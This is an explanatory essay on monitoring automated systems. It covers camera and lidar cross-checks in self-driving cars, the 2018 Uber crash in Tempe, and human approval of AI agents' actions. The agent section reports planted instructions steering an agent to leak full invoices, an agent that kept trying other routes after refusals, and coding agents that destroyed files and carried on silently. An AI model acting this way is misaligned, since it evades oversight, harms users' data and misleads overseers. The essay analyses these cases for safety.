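A system can also be right about an unfamiliar picture and wrong about a familiar one. For example, a car may read a stop sign correctly in its first snowstorm but misread a billboard in ordinary sunshine. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) therefore recommend judging a monitor by how many wrong outputs it discards. They warn that very good results at detecting unfamiliar pictures can give a false impression of safety.

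When a detector misses an object, a monitor may have no confidence score to check because the object may not appear in the detector's output at all (*TRIM*, 2026). Some monitors examine the network's internal activity instead. For camera-guided aircraft landing, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding an estimate when the network has not activated the features it normally relies on, even if the image looks valid and the output is confident.

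### Distance, movement and maps

A distance measurement can easily distinguish the moon from a traffic light. A car's lidar can detect an echo from a traffic light 50 metres away, but not from the moon, 384,000 km away. If the software places a light 50 metres ahead and the lidar finds nothing there, the software should treat the camera's detection as suspect. This check works only within the lidar's range, because a real traffic light beyond it would also go undetected.

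The car's movement provides similar evidence without a second sensor. Suppose the software mistakes the moon for a traffic light 100 metres ahead and 5 metres above the camera, which puts it 2.9 degrees above the horizon. After the car has driven 50 metres, a real light would be 5.7 degrees up, and after 75 metres, 11.3 degrees. The moon would still be at 2.9 degrees. At 65 mph the first 50 metres take 1.7 seconds, so the car could reject the moon quickly. This doesn't work if the car is standing still or if the software treats each detection as a new object, as it apparently did in the moon video.

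Even a parked car can check what it sees against a map. Uber's test cars in 2018 used maps that included traffic signals and signs, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Neither the moon nor the stop sign on the billboard would appear on such a map. But a temporary signal at roadworks would also be missing, so a car that ignored every unmapped signal would drive through some real ones.

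A system might detect that a stop sign is only a picture on a billboard by using its distance to work out its size. If the octagon is 40 metres away and spans 2.9 degrees of the camera's view, it is about 2 metres wide, whereas a standard stop sign on an ordinary American road is about 76 centimetres wide. Distance alone would not show that the sign is a picture, because there is a board at the measured distance. A printed sign of the right size would pass both checks.

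The benefit of a second sensor depends on whether it fails in the same scenes as the first. If a camera and a lidar each miss one obstacle in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same obstacle only once in a million. If all the misses instead occur in the hardest 1% of scenes, where each sensor independently misses 10% of obstacles, each still misses one in 1,000 overall, but both miss the same one in 10,000, a hundred times as many.

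Training two systems on the same data can create such shared weaknesses. If the people who labelled the recordings mistook a cardboard footballer for a pedestrian, the camera's network and the lidar's network both learn that mistake. If the recordings contain no overturned lorries, neither network learns to recognise them.

Yang and colleagues measured a related effect inside single classifiers. An earlier detector drew two signals from the same features, and in one test their correlation was 0.75, so the second mostly repeated the first. CORE's two signals had correlations of 0.30 and 0.40. A low correlation isn't enough, though, because another detector's signals were almost uncorrelated as a result of one doing no better than chance.

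### Cameras alone, or with lidar and radar?

Tesla and Waymo disagree about whether a driverless car needs more than cameras. Tesla's robotaxi has eight cameras, according to *特斯拉被困纯视觉* (roughly, "Tesla trapped by pure vision"; Eastland, 2026). Waymo's latest car has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, and also relies on detailed maps.

One argument for cameras is that people drive mainly by sight, so images must contain most of what a driver needs. Cameras are also cheap. Eastland thinks Tesla has chosen wrongly but accepts that its test cars cost far less than Waymo's and that millions of Teslas supply driving data. More data could help with rare objects, which a small fleet seldom encounters.

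Extra sensors can also cause problems, such as radar's false echoes. Volvo and Uber considered the Volvo's own emergency braking incompatible with Uber's driving system, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misinterpret each other's signals. Uber later solved the radar conflict by changing its radars' frequency, so the conflict was a reason to engineer the sensors carefully rather than to leave radar out.

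Unlike cameras, lidar and radar measure distance directly and supply their own signal, so they don't depend on daylight. In TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems*, the writer agrees with Waymo's chief executive after trying several robotaxis. Waymo has an interest in that view, and a few rides can't show how often rare errors occur.

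The evidence from Tesla is more persuasive. In *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*, Lambert (2026) reports that Musk said the service is limited at night because some pets are hard to see. Lambert argues that lidar and radar can handle this. Phantom-braking complaints rose after Tesla stopped using radar, which also suggests that radar helps, though publicity may explain part of the rise.

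The difference in fleet size is weaker evidence. Eastland says that in June 2026 Waymo had about 4,000 cars in its commercial fleet and Tesla had about 40 robotaxis, and blames the gap on regulators' doubts about cameras. But the companies also differ in their software, maps and experience. A fairer test would run the same software on the same recorded drives, with and without the lidar and radar data, and count the errors.

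Whether a system can notice that it is being misled also depends on the error. A distance sensor would help with the moon, a shadow or a dark animal at night. It would help much less with the closed freeway lanes, which Waymo's cars entered despite having lidar, because the software also has to recognize that a row of cones marks a closed lane.

### Slowing down or handing over

When a car's perception is uncertain, the car can slow down while it collects more evidence. Slowing from 65 to 45 mph shortens its stopping distance from about 100 metres to about 60. But slowing every time will annoy its passengers and may surprise the driver behind.

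Handing control to a person works only if that person is watching and has time to act. NHTSA doubts that Tesla's warnings of poor visibility leave enough time. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with an employee in the driver's seat to supervise it. NTSB found that the employee had spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down at the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes and looked up about one second before the impact.

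The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also treated the actual operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people who supervise a reliable machine stop watching it closely. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber later put two people in each car and added a camera system that chimes when the one in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds.

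### Asking before an agent acts

A web or coding agent can usually wait for an answer, so it can ask a person more easily than a system in a moving car can. But a single request may not contain enough information to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The name and recipient look fine, but the file contains the full invoices.

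Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about such requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
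| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information clearly helped, but people still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests even with the best screen. After adjustment, the summary reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the plain log, but this benefit is uncertain because the plausible range runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The unsafe requests came from instructions an attacker had planted, but an honest mistake can be just as hard to detect from a file name.

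People are worse at catching danger when it is rare. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers using its coding agent. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced a routine request for approval. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

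An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, so adding an ordinary human check behind it would have helped very little. The gap between the classifier and the testers is too wide to dismiss, even though Anthropic sells the product and testers may take less care with a test environment than with their own files. A full comparison would also include how often the classifier blocks harmless commands.

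In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents, so they evidently do consider some questions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to finish rather than trust. If so, software that learns from past approvals could learn to permit too much. One interviewee described an agent that kept trying other routes after several refusals.

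Answering 100 requests a day with a full log, at 38.6 seconds each, would also take a person more than an hour. Ten requests with a summary of the consequence would take under six minutes. It makes sense to save requests for steps that the agent can't reverse, such as sending an email or paying for an order. The answer also has to reach everyone who might act on the alert, which didn't happen when the alert at Kenwood was cancelled.

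### Working in a copy

For steps that can be reversed, an agent can work in a copy and leave the originals alone until the user accepts the changes. *Don’t Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the cases involved damage that nobody could fully repair. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases.

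One agent tried to delete a file named "~". On many systems an unquoted "~" stands for the user's personal folder, so the command deleted that folder instead. Blocking the usual deletion command offers limited protection, because an agent can delete the same file with a short Python program. A sandbox restricts access to the files, but it may also block legitimate work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", since each new capability needs configuring.

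YoloFS, the file system tested in the study, controls changes to files rather than the wording of commands. It records the state of the files as the agent works, so the agent can see what each command changed and undo it. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded 99% of the time, the same as without it, and needed fewer decisions from the user. In the three tests where agents failed to undo harmful changes, the changes had seemed to serve the goal. Restoring files also can't reverse a leak, such as an agent sending a password to a stranger.

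### When a filter removes a true alarm

Any check that can overrule a false alarm can also overrule a correct one. Suppose two independent sensors each miss 1% of real obstacles and report an obstacle in 1% of empty scenes. If a car brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle, false alarms fall to 0.01% but misses rise to nearly 2%. If it brakes when either does, misses fall to 0.01% but false alarms rise to nearly 2%. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) says that a good monitor should make a system safer without making it less available, which is difficult when the same threshold affects both.

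The car in Tempe had a filter of this kind. Uber was concerned that false alarms would make its cars brake or swerve violently for no reason, so when the software detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator during that second.

The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. NTSB reconstructed what the software made of her:

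| Seconds before impact | Label | What the software expected or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown, alternately | Moving along the next lane, or standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
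| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane, so it planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, so the one-second delay began |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

The sensors had detected her in plenty of time. But each time the label changed, the software ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it never identified her as crossing the road. The designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The changing labels would have been good evidence for a check of consistency over time, since any object labeled a vehicle, then unknown, then a bicycle within three seconds calls for caution.

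The filter made the crash worse, but it was not the main cause. The car was travelling at about 43 mph when the delay began and hit her at about 39 mph. By a rough calculation, braking immediately within Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly the car could brake would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph. With the more sudden braking that Uber later allowed, it would have been about 23 mph. Over four seconds of misreading had already used up most of the available time. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and linked several contributing causes to Uber's poor safety culture.

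The Volvo's own emergency braking, which was separate from Uber's driving system, might have saved the pedestrian, but Uber had switched it off while Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of her movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The braking avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

Uber removed the one-second delay, kept each object's history when its label changed, and left Volvo's automatic braking on. It reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so this doesn't show whether they would increase at 45 mph. At higher speeds, a car still needs time to tell a shadow from a person. It can use that time to sound a warning and begin braking gently, though it will sometimes slow down for a shadow.
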